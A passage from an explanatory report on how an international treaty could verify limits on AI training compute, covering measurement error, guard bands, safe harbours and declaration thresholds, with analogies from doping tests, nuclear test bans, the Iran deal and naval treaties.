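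An inspector could also add up all the declared and verified work in a data centre and compare it with what the chips could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this compute accounting and rates its feasibility as medium. If the example's chips could never exceed 60% utilisation, they could have done at most 1.44×10^24 FLOP in 13.7 days. Subtracting the declared run leaves 4.8×10^23 FLOP, too little for a second run above the limit. The method can therefore rule out a large hidden run, but it doesn't show whether the declared run was lawful. It also needs an agreed treatment of recomputation, because the chips may perform 1.5×10^25 FLOP during a run declared at 10^25.

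Purpose-built meters could in principle provide a total for one particular model, which neither a bill nor a power meter can do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a separate processor beside each AI chip that would record how many operations went into every intermediate result. The processor would attach this number to the result as a receipt and pass both to the next chip. Inspectors could trace the receipts back to the random starting weights and add them up, but the system would have to track shared results to avoid counting them twice.

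No working prototypes exist, according to an assessment cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The paper suggests using existing counters for domestic rules where companies cooperate, and reserving guarantee processors in tamper-proof enclosures for international agreements. This distinction is sensible because a data centre's operator controls the software that collects the counter readings.

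Until such meters exist, inspectors could measure utilisation themselves. They could choose a few short stretches of the run at random, have the developer repeat them under supervision from saved checkpoints on the same chips, and read the counters. If this gave U to within 1%, and outside records gave N and L to within 0.5% each, the combined error would be about 1.2%, small enough to distinguish 9.6×10^23 from 10^24. This assumes that the rest of the run went at the same speed as the sample, and the evidence for that would still come mainly from the developer's own training log.

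## Tolerances, safe harbours and guard bands

Even a good measurement has some error, so a treaty needs a rule for runs whose range of possible totals includes the limit. Negotiators could easily misunderstand each other, because "a 10% margin" can mean five different things. The table shows each meaning for a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

| Term | Meaning | With a figure of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | The total above which a run is forbidden | Raising it by 10% makes every run up to 1.1×10^24 lawful |
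| Measurement uncertainty | How far an estimate may be from the true total | An estimate of 10^24 could mean 9×10^23 or 1.1×10^24 |
| Required accuracy | How good a developer's reported estimate must be | A developer whose estimate could be 15% off must improve it |
| Enforcement tolerance | An excess that the enforcer does not treat as a breach | A run of 1.05×10^24 exceeds the limit, but the enforcer takes no action |
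| Safe harbour | A range or procedure that guarantees compliant treatment | A developer who declares at most 9×10^23 by the agreed method is safe even if a later measurement shows more |

A developer would not be punished for a run of 1.05×10^24 FLOP under either a higher limit or a tolerance. But developers have a right to use all of a higher limit, whereas the enforcer can withdraw a tolerance from a developer who abuses it. Measurement uncertainty differs from the other four because it depends on the instruments and records, not on anyone granting it, so the parties can only decide how to deal with it.

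### What the EU's 30% rule does

The European Commission requires estimates to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure, but this does not raise the threshold. A provider must notify the Commission if its best estimate is 1.1×10^25 FLOP, even though the true total could be as low as 7.7×10^24. It need not do so if its best estimate is 9×10^24, although the true total could be as high as 1.17×10^25.

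The rule is not a safe harbour either. If the second provider's total turns out to be 1.05×10^25, its report was accurate enough, but the model is still over the threshold. The Commission does not specify whether a careful estimate would protect the provider from a fine for failing to notify. However, when a provider argues that its model should not count as a systemic risk, the Commission considers how far the total exceeds 10^25, so a model at 1.05×10^25 has an easier case than one at 5×10^25.

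Suppose a treaty copied the 30% rule. If a developer reports a total of R, the true total lies between 0.7R and 1.3R. With a limit of 10^24, a run is safely under if R is below 7.7×10^23, which keeps 1.3R below the limit, and safely over if R is above 1.43×10^24, which puts 0.7R above it. Between those figures, the run could be on either side of the limit. For the example run's 9.6×10^23, the true total could be anything from 6.7×10^23 to 1.25×10^24, and its developer would have to cut the training data from 8 trillion tokens to 6.4 trillion to be safely under.

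The treaty would also have to keep the words "of the reported estimate", because if the 30% were a share of the true total, the two figures would be 7×10^23 and 1.3×10^24.

The Commission says it allows a 30% margin of error because precise estimates are difficult to make, for example before training is complete. That difficulty mostly disappears when the run ends and the developer has full logs. A treaty could therefore accept a 30% margin in an application to start a run and require a much smaller one, perhaps 2%, in the final declaration.

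### Where to set the decision point

*Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), which engineers know as JCGM 106, is the standard guide to deciding whether a measured value breaks a limit. Eight international bodies produced it, including the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML). Its "tolerance limit" is the legal limit itself, so treaty drafters who borrow from it should change the term.

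The simplest rule is to act whenever the measured value exceeds the limit. OIML calls this "shared risk", because both sides bear the consequences of mistakes. If the measured value is very close to the limit, the chance of a wrong decision is about 50% either way. An enforcer can instead use a guard band, which separates the decision point from the limit. Setting the decision point above the limit produces fewer false findings but more missed breaches, and setting it below does the opposite.

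Suppose the standard uncertainty, which is the typical size of the error, is 15% of the limit, or 1.5×10^23 FLOP. The EU's 30% would correspond to this if the true total fell within the stated range about 95% of the time. When errors follow the normal bell curve, 5% of measurements are too high by more than 1.645 standard uncertainties. To accuse no more than 5% of developers whose true total is exactly at the limit, the enforcer should act only above

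10^24 + 1.645 × (1.5×10^23) ≈ 1.25×10^24 FLOP.

An enforcer who instead wants to pass no more than 5% of runs at the limit should act on anything above about 7.5×10^23. The table shows how often each rule would give the wrong result.

| Enforcer acts above | Lawful run of 9.6×10^23 treated as a breach | Run of 1.2×10^24 missed | Run of 1.5×10^24 missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5×10^23 | 92% | 0.1% | Almost never |
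| 10^24 | 39% | 9% | 0.04% |
| 1.25×10^24 | 3% | 63% | 5% |

Someone who thinks, as Scher and colleagues do, that a single missed breach could be catastrophic might prefer the lowest decision point. But to have a 95% chance of passing, a developer would then have to keep its true total to about 5×10^23, half the treaty limit. The highest decision point protects developers well, but it reliably catches only runs at least 50% over the limit.

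Even with the highest decision point, many accusations could be false. Suppose 95 of every 100 developers train at 9.6×10^23 and the other five at 1.2×10^24. An enforcer who acts on estimates above 1.25×10^24 would accuse, on average, 2.5 of the lawful developers and 1.8 of the other five, so more than half of the accusations would be wrong. In a similar example from OIML, a factory that tests electrical resistors rejects 16 of every 100, and seven of those 16 are good. Mistakes are most common when many values lie close to the limit, and a prohibition would push them there.

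The treaty must also specify what the 15% is a percentage of. In an example about speeding, OIML treats the uncertainty as a percentage of the measured value. The same calculation here would move the decision point from 1.25×10^24 to 1.33×10^24, a difference of twice the example run's margin.

Better measurement reduces both kinds of mistake. If inspectors could cut the uncertainty to 1.2% by supervising reruns of short stretches of training, an enforcer who accepted a 5% chance of a false finding for a run at the limit could act on estimates above 1.02×10^24. The enforcer would then almost never accuse the developer of the example run or miss a run of 1.2×10^24.

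Inspectors don't need that precision for every run. OIML describes a laboratory that screens animals for nandrolone, a banned growth promoter that also occurs naturally in some of them. The threshold is 2.00 micrograms per litre, and the laboratory treats a sample as suspect from 2.37. A suspect sample leads to a second, confirming procedure. (The laboratory multiplies its uncertainty by 1.83 instead of 1.645 because it estimated that uncertainty from only ten samples. Treaty inspectors with few well-documented runs to learn from would need a similar correction.)

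A treaty could use the ordinary compute estimate in the same way, to choose which runs to measure again. The screening point could then be as low as 7.5×10^23, because a false alarm would lead to an inspection, not an accusation. Only the precise measurement could support a finding of breach. This seems the best way to handle the trade-off, provided developers keep the checkpoints and chips that inspectors need to repeat the measurements.

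### Doping tests, speeding and diesel cars

Anti-doping laboratories use a guard band almost identical to the one in the treaty example. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) permits some drugs up to a threshold concentration in urine, but laboratories report a violation only when the concentration exceeds a higher "decision limit". This limit is the threshold plus 1.645 times the largest standard uncertainty that WADA allows a laboratory, rounded up to two significant figures. The 2021 figures are in WADA's *Izšķiršanas robežas apstiprinātā eksogēno sliekšņa vielu daudzuma noteikšanai ar analīzes metodēm* (2020), the Latvian translation of a technical document.

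For morphine, the threshold is 1.00 microgram per millilitre and the allowed uncertainty is 15%. The calculation gives a decision limit of 1.25, as in the treaty example, and rounding raises it to 1.30. Salbutamol, an asthma drug, has a threshold of 1.00, an allowed uncertainty of 10% and a decision limit of 1.20. For the stimulant ephedrine, the threshold is 10, the allowed uncertainty is 5% and the decision limit is 11. LawInSport's *WADA releases four laboratory technical documents for 2022* reports that a newer version has replaced the 2021 document.

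Several details of WADA's rules would suit a treaty. Because the decision limit depends on the largest allowed uncertainty and not on each laboratory's own, nobody gains from measuring badly. A laboratory reports a result between the threshold and the decision limit as negative, but advises the authorities to consider it when planning future tests. Laboratories cut off extra digits instead of rounding, so a reading of 216.7 does not exceed a decision limit of 216. An athlete whose sample also contains a diuretic or another masking agent loses the benefit of the salbutamol threshold, unless the athlete has an approved exemption.

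A result above the decision limit can still have an innocent explanation. In September 2017, the cyclist Christopher Froome gave a sample containing more salbutamol than the limit allowed. WADA (2018) accepted that the result was "not inconsistent" with a permitted inhaled dose, and did not appeal when cycling's governing body closed the case. The guard band allowed for laboratory error, but not for doubt about whether the concentration proved that Froome had taken too much. A guard band for compute has the same weakness, because it doesn't resolve disputes over whether to count the compute used for synthetic data or a dropped branch.

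The accepted rate of false findings is a policy choice, and in some fields it is much lower than 5%. For growth hormone, WADA's decision limits allow a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, according to *Statistical methodology for age-adjustment of the GH-2000 score detecting growth hormone misuse*. With a standard uncertainty of 15%, the same rate would move a treaty's decision point to 1.56×10^24. A false accusation against a state could be serious enough to justify that caution, but the enforcer would then miss most runs less than 50% over the limit.

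OIML gives the example of a speed radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded the limit, the police should act only at 107 km/h or above. Actual margins are often cruder. In England and Wales, the National Police Chiefs' Council suggests acting from 10% plus 2 mph above the limit, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. With the radar in OIML's example, 32 mph would be enough for 99.9% confidence, so part of this margin is better described as a tolerance.

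The EU's rules on diesel cars led to a dispute over who may grant a margin. The Euro 6 standard limits a diesel car's emissions of nitrogen oxides to 80 milligrams per kilometre. For the EU's new tests on real roads, the Commission adopted "conformity factors" in 2016, which multiplied this limit. The first factor, 2.1, allowed 168 milligrams and gave manufacturers time to adapt. The second, 1.5, allowed 120 milligrams and was supposed to cover the error of the portable instruments.

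Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors. In December 2018, the EU's General Court annulled them, ruling that the Commission had no power to change the Euro 6 limits in this way. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in January 2022 because the regulation did not directly concern the cities, so they had no right to sue. It did not rule on whether the factors were lawful.

The General Court's judgment no longer stands, but the problem the court identified would also arise under a treaty. A technical committee free to choose the decision point could move it from 1.02×10^24 to 1.56×10^24 without amending the limit. The treaty should therefore set the acceptable rate of false findings. The committee would then only have to determine the measurement uncertainty, which is a technical question.

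### Whether a known tolerance becomes the new limit

Developers who know about a tolerance can plan to use it. Suppose the enforcer relies on declarations by 6PD and acts only above 1.25×10^24 FLOP. The developer of the example run could then train on 10.4 trillion tokens instead of 8 trillion and declare 1.248×10^24. The guard band is meant to protect developers from random errors, but this developer knows the declared figure exactly in advance and can aim just below the decision point. Independent measurement makes this riskier. With an uncertainty of 15%, a developer whose true total is 1.2×10^24 has a 37% chance of a reading above the decision point.

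If every developer used the whole tolerance, the limit would in effect rise by 25%. That is small compared with the thousandfold difference between the strictest and most lenient treaty drafts. Drafters who expect this rise could set the legal limit at 8×10^23 to put the decision point at about 10^24. However, a developer who stayed within the legal limit would then have 20% less compute than a rival who used the whole tolerance.

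An enforcer could try to prevent this by keeping the decision point secret, but for a treaty a published figure is better. Secrecy may work for a national police force, but the parties to a treaty would have to agree on the figure, and each government could tell its own laboratories. A developer that knew its true total would also learn something about the figure each time the enforcer took no action. Secrecy could also hide unequal treatment, such as inspectors acting at 1.05×10^24 against one state and at 1.2×10^24 against another.

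A margin can also shrink over time. The EU lowered its factor for nitrogen oxides from 2.1 to 1.43 and later to 1.10 for newly approved models. WADA can revise its allowed uncertainties when comparisons between laboratories produce new data. A treaty could start with an allowed uncertainty of 15% and reduce it to 5% and then 1.2%, which would lower the decision point from 1.25×10^24 to 1.08×10^24 and then 1.02×10^24. These reductions should take effect automatically on fixed dates unless the parties agree to delay them. Otherwise, a state that benefits from the wide margin could refuse to narrow it.

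The most promising reply is a safe harbour that developers earn by keeping good records. A developer could qualify by registering its counting method before the run, storing the raw readings from the chips and declaring no more than 9.8×10^23 FLOP. If a better measurement later put the total at 1.01×10^24, the enforcer would not treat it as a breach. The example run would qualify. Unlike a tolerance, this safe harbour gives developers no reason to aim above the limit, because the figure they declare has to be below it. A developer should lose the safe harbour if its records prove false, and should not get it if records are missing.

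Repeated excesses deserve less leniency than a single one, since random errors should fall on both sides of the true value. Suppose a developer completes five runs that each measure 1.15×10^24, below the decision point of 1.25×10^24 for a single run. If the five errors are independent, the uncertainty of their average is 15% divided by the square root of five, or 6.7%. This lowers the decision point for the average to 1.11×10^24, which the developer's average exceeds. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar distinction when they agreed to excuse only one or two slight, unintended breaches of their nuclear test limit per year.

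This test fails if the errors have a common cause. If the inspectors' method gives readings that are 15% too high for that developer's type of model, all five runs could be lawful. The inspectors should check one run by a different method before they accuse the developer.

### Errors in a method the party chose

A developer that may choose its own estimation method can make several estimates and declare the lowest. Suppose the limit is 10^24, the developer's true total is 1.1×10^24, and it makes three honest, independent estimates, each with a standard uncertainty of 1.5×10^23. The lowest of the three will on average be about 9.7×10^23, so a run 10% over the limit would appear to be 3% under it, even though each estimate meets the required accuracy. A guard band would then give the developer a second advantage.

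The treaty can prevent this by requiring the developer to name its method before the run and use it afterwards. Changing the method should require the inspectors' consent, and the developer should then have to report the total by both the old and new methods. Prescribing one method for everyone would be simpler still. Doping tests show what can happen without a common standard. For many banned substances, WADA sets no decision limit, and any amount that a laboratory can reliably detect may count as positive. *Are doping tests in sports trustworthy?* objects that some laboratories can detect smaller amounts than others, so an athlete's result may depend on which laboratory tests the sample.

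A tolerance should not cover known errors. OIML assumes that the person measuring has already corrected for every significant systematic effect they recognise, and its guard bands cover only what remains. A developer who knows that 6PD leaves out attention operations should have to add them to the declared figure rather than treat them as part of a 30% margin.

Uncertainty from poor records is harder to judge. A developer that lost its logs in a fire and one that never kept any may be equally honest, and both may have an uncertainty of 30%. If each developer's guard band depended on its own uncertainty, both would gain from having less evidence. The treaty should therefore base the guard band on the uncertainty that a competent developer can achieve, as WADA does for laboratories. Any uncertainty beyond that would count against the developer, much as reviewers of greenhouse gas inventories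 replace doubtful figures with ones unlikely to favour the country that reported them.

Tolerance is easiest to justify for the random error that remains after a developer has used the prescribed method properly. Instruments vary and samples of a run differ slightly from the whole, and more effort cannot remove these errors. There is also a case for leniency about forecasts, because a developer cannot know before the run how often chips will fail or exactly how long post-training will take. But that leniency should apply only to the forecast, because once training begins the developer can keep a running total and stop before the total reaches the limit.

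## Disputed quantities in earlier arms agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with forecasts when they limited the size of nuclear tests, because a bomb's designers cannot know its exact yield before it explodes. Yield is the energy released, measured in kilotons (kt), each equal to a thousand tons of TNT. The two states took 16 years to agree on how to check the limit. Their dispute was mainly about measurement, while Iran's nuclear agreement and the 1922 naval treaty led to more argument about what to count.

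### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974 prohibited underground weapon tests above 150 kt from 31 March 1976. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a Soviet delegate's memoir, describes how negotiators finished the text in about three weeks and left the threshold blank. President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev agreed on the number when they met in Moscow.

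Each side had to estimate the other's yields from abroad, using instruments that record earthquakes. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains the method. Analysts measured the size of a seismic wave, corrected it for distance and expressed it as a magnitude on a logarithmic scale. They then found the yield from

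M = A + B log Y + bias correction,

where M is the magnitude, Y is the yield, and A and B are constants fitted to explosions of known yield. The bias correction allows for differences between test sites.

Those known explosions were mostly American, and analysts had calibrated the formula for the Nevada test site. The rock deep under Nevada is hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the seismic energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, is on old, cold rock that transmits the waves well, so the same bomb produces a signal about 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units larger there.

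The American constants were secret, but an illustrative B of 0.8 shows how much the correction mattered. The table is for a hypothetical Soviet test of exactly 150 kt and an assumed true difference of 0.35 between the sites.

| Bias correction used | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 411 kt |
| 0.15 | 267 kt |
| 0.25 | 200 kt |
| 0.30 | 173 kt |
| 0.35 | 150 kt |
| 0.40 | 130 kt |

An error of only 0.05 in the correction would therefore make a lawful test look 15% too large.

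### The accusations of the 1980s

In December 1985, President Reagan reported to Congress that the Soviet Union "has likely violated" the treaty, a finding quoted in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*. His March 1987 report repeated the finding.

The Heritage Foundation set out the case against the Soviet Union in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984). It argued that any bias correction was a guess, but that analysts could still accurately compare tests in the same area because they shared the same bias. It said most of the suspicious tests took place in one part of the Kazakhstan site. The Foundation also complained that the Carter administration had introduced a correction in 1977 instead of challenging the Soviet Union. That timing helps explain why people distrusted later corrections, even when scientists had good reasons for them.

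Comparing tests at one site showed that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan became markedly larger about two years after the treaty was signed. If the earlier ones had already been at the limit, the later ones must have been above it, but the comparison could not show that the earlier ones were at the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions another possible explanation for the increase, that the Soviet Union had moved its largest tests to Kazakhstan from its Arctic site.

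Panels of seismologists repeatedly advised the American government to use a larger bias correction, and the government increased it several times. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the neglect of geology for the high estimates and the false accusations.

The Office of Technology Assessment reproduces unclassified estimates by the seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues for the six largest explosions in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. With a correction of 0.35, the estimates range from 140 to 176 kt and average 152.7 kt. Including surface waves, which largely bypass the hot rock under Nevada, lowers the average to 149.7 kt. The two averages are not fully independent, because Sykes and colleagues chose 0.35 to make estimates from the two kinds of wave agree. With the illustrative B of 0.8, a correction of 0.30 would have raised the first average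 to 176 kt.

About ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had a best estimate above the 150-kiloton limit, though the count depends on the estimation method. The method that gives this count also put about as many American tests over the limit, so acting on every high estimate would have meant accusing both countries. The similar counts are good evidence that the high readings came at least partly from measurement error. Statistical studies of the whole Soviet series also found a pattern consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

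### What a factor of two meant

American officials described their uncertainty as a factor of two, meaning the true yield would fall between half and twice the estimate 95% of the time. In 1987, the Defense Department told the Senate that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kt might really have been as large as 300 kt. This was true but misleading, because a 300 kt test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 kt or less, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The chance that three such tests in a row would all measure that low was about one in 64,000. A state that tried to cheat would also risk an error in the other direction, which could make a 300 kt test look like 450 kt.

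The calculation for three tests assumes that their errors are independent. If the bias correction were too large, every Soviet test would look too small, and a state that knew this could exploit it repeatedly. Combining three independent seismic methods could reduce random uncertainty from a factor of two to about 1.5, but would not remove an error in the correction for the site. The parties could remove that error only by measuring explosions of known yield at the site. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that this calibration would reduce the uncertainty to a factor of 1.3, the same as in Nevada.

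Short training runs carried out under supervision could provide the same kind of calibration for a compute treaty. The resulting correction would be easier to defend if the parties agreed on it before anyone used it to argue that a particular run complied with or violated the treaty.

### Slight, unintended breaches

The Soviet Union also raised the idea of an understanding about mistakes in the spring of 1974, and the two governments discussed it again that autumn and in 1976. *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, includes the full text. Because nobody could predict yields precisely, "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation, but they would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations. The United States added that it would review every breach to make sure it was not part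 of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

This understanding covered errors in prediction. It did not cover lawful tests that the other side measured as too large, which was the problem in the 1980s. It also did not define "slight", so a state could call 160 kt slight and its rival could disagree. They could discuss the disagreement in consultations, but had no procedure for resolving it.

A compute treaty has less need for such an allowance because a training run, unlike an explosion, can be stopped just before it reaches the limit. The duty to consult is more useful because it would let a state ask about a reading of 1.02×10^24 FLOP without first declaring a breach.

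### The joint experiment and the 1990 protocol

Both states said in 1976 that they would observe the limit, but neither ratified the treaty for many years. The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet tests on site with a technique called CORRTEX, in which a crew lowers an electrical cable into a hole, typically about ten metres from the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The claimed uncertainty was a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kt. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that seismic measurements could be as accurate once the site was calibrated, without foreign crews attending every test.

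The two governments settled the matter by trying the methods together. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, specialists from the two countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. Scientists from both countries then measured one explosion in Nevada in August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan that September. On the day of the second explosion, the White House claimed that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective (Reagan Library, 1988), but a claim made so soon is not good evidence of the method's accuracy. The more lasting benefit was that each side could compare the two methods on the same explosion.

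A new protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974) followed in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December. Under the protocol, the other side may measure the yield of any test planned above 50 kt, using on-site measurements, seismic methods or both. For tests planned above 35 kt, it may inspect the site and check the data it has received. Both thresholds are far below the treaty's 150 kt limit, so a test planned just under 50 kt would have to yield about three times as much as planned to breach it.

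The protocol also guarantees some measurements even in years with few large tests. If a state carries out fewer than two tests above 50 kt in any of the first five years, the other state may measure two of its largest tests that year. Inspectors of training runs should have a similar right to measure a few runs well below the limit. Otherwise, they may have no recent experience with a state's chips when a difficult case arises.

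When a test has an unusual physical arrangement, the other side can require a reference test in a standard arrangement. A similar comparison would help with unusual AI models, for which formula-based estimates of utilisation can be badly wrong. Inspectors could measure an ordinary model on the same machines to find out how much of a discrepancy comes from the unusual model's design.

The protocol also counts explosions as one test if they take place within a circle two kilometres across and within a tenth of a second, and it applies the limit to their combined yield. This rule depends on distance and time, which inspectors can check, rather than on whether a state intended a single test. A limit on all training on a model within twelve months would work in much the same way.

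The treaty exempts peaceful explosions, such as those for engineering projects, which a separate agreement covers. Its protocol treats every underground nuclear explosion at a weapons test site as a weapon test, which leaves less room for dispute over purpose. A compute treaty could similarly count all training at a declared data centre, whatever the developer says it is for.

The measurements were still inexact. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a reading of 150 kt corresponds to a true yield between about 115 and 195 kt. The two states could probably accept this because an occasional test slightly above the limit would gain them little. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that drafters may want to avoid setting a threshold just below the yields at which especially significant tests become possible. The drafters of a compute limit should do the same, but they have much less evidence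 about where the equivalent boundary lies.

### Iran's uranium and heavy water

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six other states, known as the JCPOA, capped Iran's uranium enrichment at 3.67% and its stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms for 15 years, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. It also limited Iran's heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons, to 130 tonnes. International inspectors could weigh and sample the material, so measurement caused less trouble than it had with nuclear tests.

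The 300-kilogram limit applied to uranium hexafluoride, which is about 68% uranium by weight, so it allowed about 203 kilograms of uranium itself. Someone who missed the difference would think a stock reported as 250 kilograms of uranium was within the limit, although it would be equivalent to 370 kilograms of hexafluoride. This is the same kind of mistake as counting a multiplication and its addition as one operation when a treaty counts them as two.

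Disputes over the Iran nuclear agreement were mostly about what counted toward its limits. A Joint Commission of all the parties interpreted the agreement and made several decisions just before Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, when Iran's compliance led to sanctions relief. On 24 December 2015, the Joint Commission (2015) approved Iran's plan to send abroad reactor fuel plates containing nearly 20% enriched uranium, with provision for their return. On 14 January, the Joint Commission (2016) required Iran to move any heavy water above 130 tonnes out of the country, so the limit applied to heavy water in Iran. A limit on domestic training compute would similarly let a developer have a teacher model generate its training data in another state.

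The Institute for Science and International Security's *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed* (2016) called these decisions exemptions and, in one case, a loophole. An unnamed official told the Institute that without them, some Iranian facilities would not have complied in time. The Commission described each decision as a "common understanding" of what the parties had already promised. The dispute was partly over whether the Commission had interpreted the limits or relaxed them.

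Secrecy made the dispute worse. The Commission did not announce its decisions. The Institute revealed the exemptions in September 2016, and in December the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) released eight of the Commission's documents. The Washington Institute concluded that four of them granted Iran concessions beyond the agreement's text. Some of the decisions may have been reasonable, but outsiders could not judge them when they were made. A technical body that interprets a compute limit should publish its counting decisions with reasons, even if it keeps the details of particular models secret.

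A later decision is a better model for a compute treaty. Some enriched material remained in the equipment of a plant that processed uranium powder. The Joint Commission (2017) agreed to exclude this material and the plant's output from Iran's stock for at most 120 days while Iran diluted them to the level of natural uranium or below. For an abandoned run that stayed below the limit, a compute treaty could similarly exclude the compute from later totals only if the developer destroyed all the run's checkpoints by a deadline.

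The heavy-water dispute of 2016 was about how much tolerance to allow above a limit. The IAEA reported that Iran had 130.9 tonnes in February and 130.1 in November, about 0.7% and 0.08% over the 130-tonne limit. Both times, Iran got back under the limit by sending heavy water abroad. The agreement had no equivalent of the test ban's understanding on slight breaches, so even a tiny excess could raise doubts about Iran's good faith. For a training compute limit of 10^24 FLOP, the same percentages would mean totals of 1.007×10^24 and 1.0008×10^24 FLOP.

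A developer cannot correct an excess in that way, because nobody can undo operations a chip has performed. Deleting the model or returning to an earlier checkpoint would remove only the product of the extra training. The treaty should specify whether doing either promptly and under inspection reduces the penalty for a small mistake.

The Joint Commission could settle disputes over individual counts, but it could not keep the United States from withdrawing from the agreement in 2018. By mid-2019, the remaining parties had asked experts to find practical ways for Iran to export its surplus uranium and heavy water, according to World Nuclear News' *Joint Commission discusses practical solutions to Iran deal* (2019). Iran's compliance with the limits had depended on other countries accepting this surplus.

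### The weight of a warship

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the warships of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. A battleship could displace at most 35,000 tons and a cruiser 10,000. A ship displaces its own weight in water, but that weight changes with what is on board, so the treaty needed a standard condition for measuring it.

The drafters chose "standard displacement", which included the crew, weapons, ammunition, provisions and fresh water for the crew, but not fuel or reserve boiler water. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, describes this as a compromise. American ships had to cross oceans and needed much more fuel than Italian ships, which mostly served in the Mediterranean. If fuel had counted, American designers would have had less weight left for guns and armour. Excluding it reduced this disadvantage but did not remove it.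 Leaving recomputation out of a compute count would likewise help a state whose chips have too little memory.

This settled what to include well enough that the drafters of later treaties kept the definition. The 1930 treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended it to all surface warships and gave submarines a separate rule, which also excluded lubricating oil, fresh water and ballast water. The 1936 treaty kept the surface-ship definition.

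Once the definition was fixed, navies designed ships around it. Pen and Sword Books' description of *Warships After Washington* mentions "many ingenious attempts" to get the most power from the permitted weight. Weight that the definition excluded could also help protect a ship, because tanks of oil or water along its sides absorb some of a torpedo's force.

Another clause allowed up to 3,000 extra tons when a navy rebuilt an existing battleship or carrier to protect it from aircraft and submarines. The United States applied it to *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, two carriers it was still converting from unfinished battlecruisers. It listed each at 33,000 tons, although each came to about 36,000. This is a good reason to cap any allowance for safety training at a fixed amount and to define exactly which models qualify.

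Some navies exceeded the limits, and the dispute was then about false declarations rather than the definition. Naval Gazing calls Japan's *Mogami* cruisers probably the worst violators. In *The History of Arms Control Treaty Violations*, a Senate speech given during the debate over Soviet compliance, McClure also accused Italy of breaking the naval treaties.

Other navies could roughly check a declared weight from a ship's dimensions. Suppose a cruiser is 190 metres long and 19 metres wide, its hull reaches 5.5 metres below the waterline, and the underwater part of the hull fills half of a box with those dimensions. The ship displaces about 10,000 tons of seawater. If the hull reaches 6 metres below the waterline, the ship displaces about 10,900 tons. An observer in the harbour could see the extra half metre, but the ship's owner could say that the additional 900 tons were fuel, and the observer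 could not check this without knowing what was in the tanks.

The rule that made the limit fairer also made it harder to enforce. Subtracting recomputation from a hardware log creates the same difficulty. No joint inspection resolved the naval dispute. Japan left the treaty system at the end of 1936, and the limits soon collapsed.

### Evidence that the accused cannot withdraw

Nuclear tests and warships leave physical evidence that other states can examine. An underground explosion sends out seismic waves that instruments in other countries can record, even if the testing state declares nothing. The United States kept its own recordings of Soviet tests and could recalculate their yields whenever the bias correction improved. A warship can be measured as long as it is afloat.

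A training run may leave no evidence comparable to that available in earlier arms disputes. When it ends, the chips move on to other work. The finished weights do not show how many tokens or discarded steps went into training, and the detailed logs and checkpoints usually belong to the developer. If the developer has deleted or altered them, no one can recover the total years later, even with a better formula.

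The other parties therefore need to collect evidence while the run is in progress. A developer could send encrypted chip readings and regular checkpoint records to an archive outside its state's control, which would be opened only in a dispute and under agreed rules. Inspectors could then recalculate an old total when their methods improved, as seismologists did with old recordings. The archive would cover only declared runs and would be only as reliable as the instruments sending it data. If a state trained a model in a secret data centre, distant instruments might not record it.

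## Declaration bands below a prohibited limit

Inspectors can collect evidence during a run only if they know about it. A limit alone doesn't guarantee this, because a developer who plans to stop at 9.6×10^23 FLOP doesn't have to report the run under a limit of 10^24. Three of the four treaty drafts that contain numbers therefore add a lower threshold. Developers may train freely below this threshold, and all training above the limit is prohibited. In the declaration band between the two, a run is lawful if the developer reports it or, in the stricter drafts, gets an authority's approval.

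The band also creates an offence, failing to declare a run, that is much easier to prove than exceeding the limit. Inspectors would have to know the example run's total to within 4% to show that it exceeded 10^24, but they could use an estimate that was too high by a factor of 90 to show that the developer should have declared it under a lower threshold of 10^22.

### What the strictest draft requires

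Scher and colleagues require both a report and approval for training runs in their band, from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP. Before training starts, the state must give the treaty's technical body an estimate of the run's total compute and access to all the training code and data. The technical body's staff examine the code and data under supervision, and their access is logged. They may ask for further documents, and may refuse the run if they do not get enough access. Inspectors representing the United States and China must then approve the run in writing at the data centre, and either side can withhold approval or demand changes. The inspectors also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, so a small run can be unlawful because of its method.

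During the run, the technical body can monitor training and ask for checkpoints, including the finished model. It can pause the run, or a whole class of runs, if a model shows worrying abilities. For uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, it may approve runs within the band by default or allow runs above the limit.

The thresholds can change without a new treaty. The technical body proposes a change, and any member of the Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, can veto it. If waiting would create a security risk, the technical body's director can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

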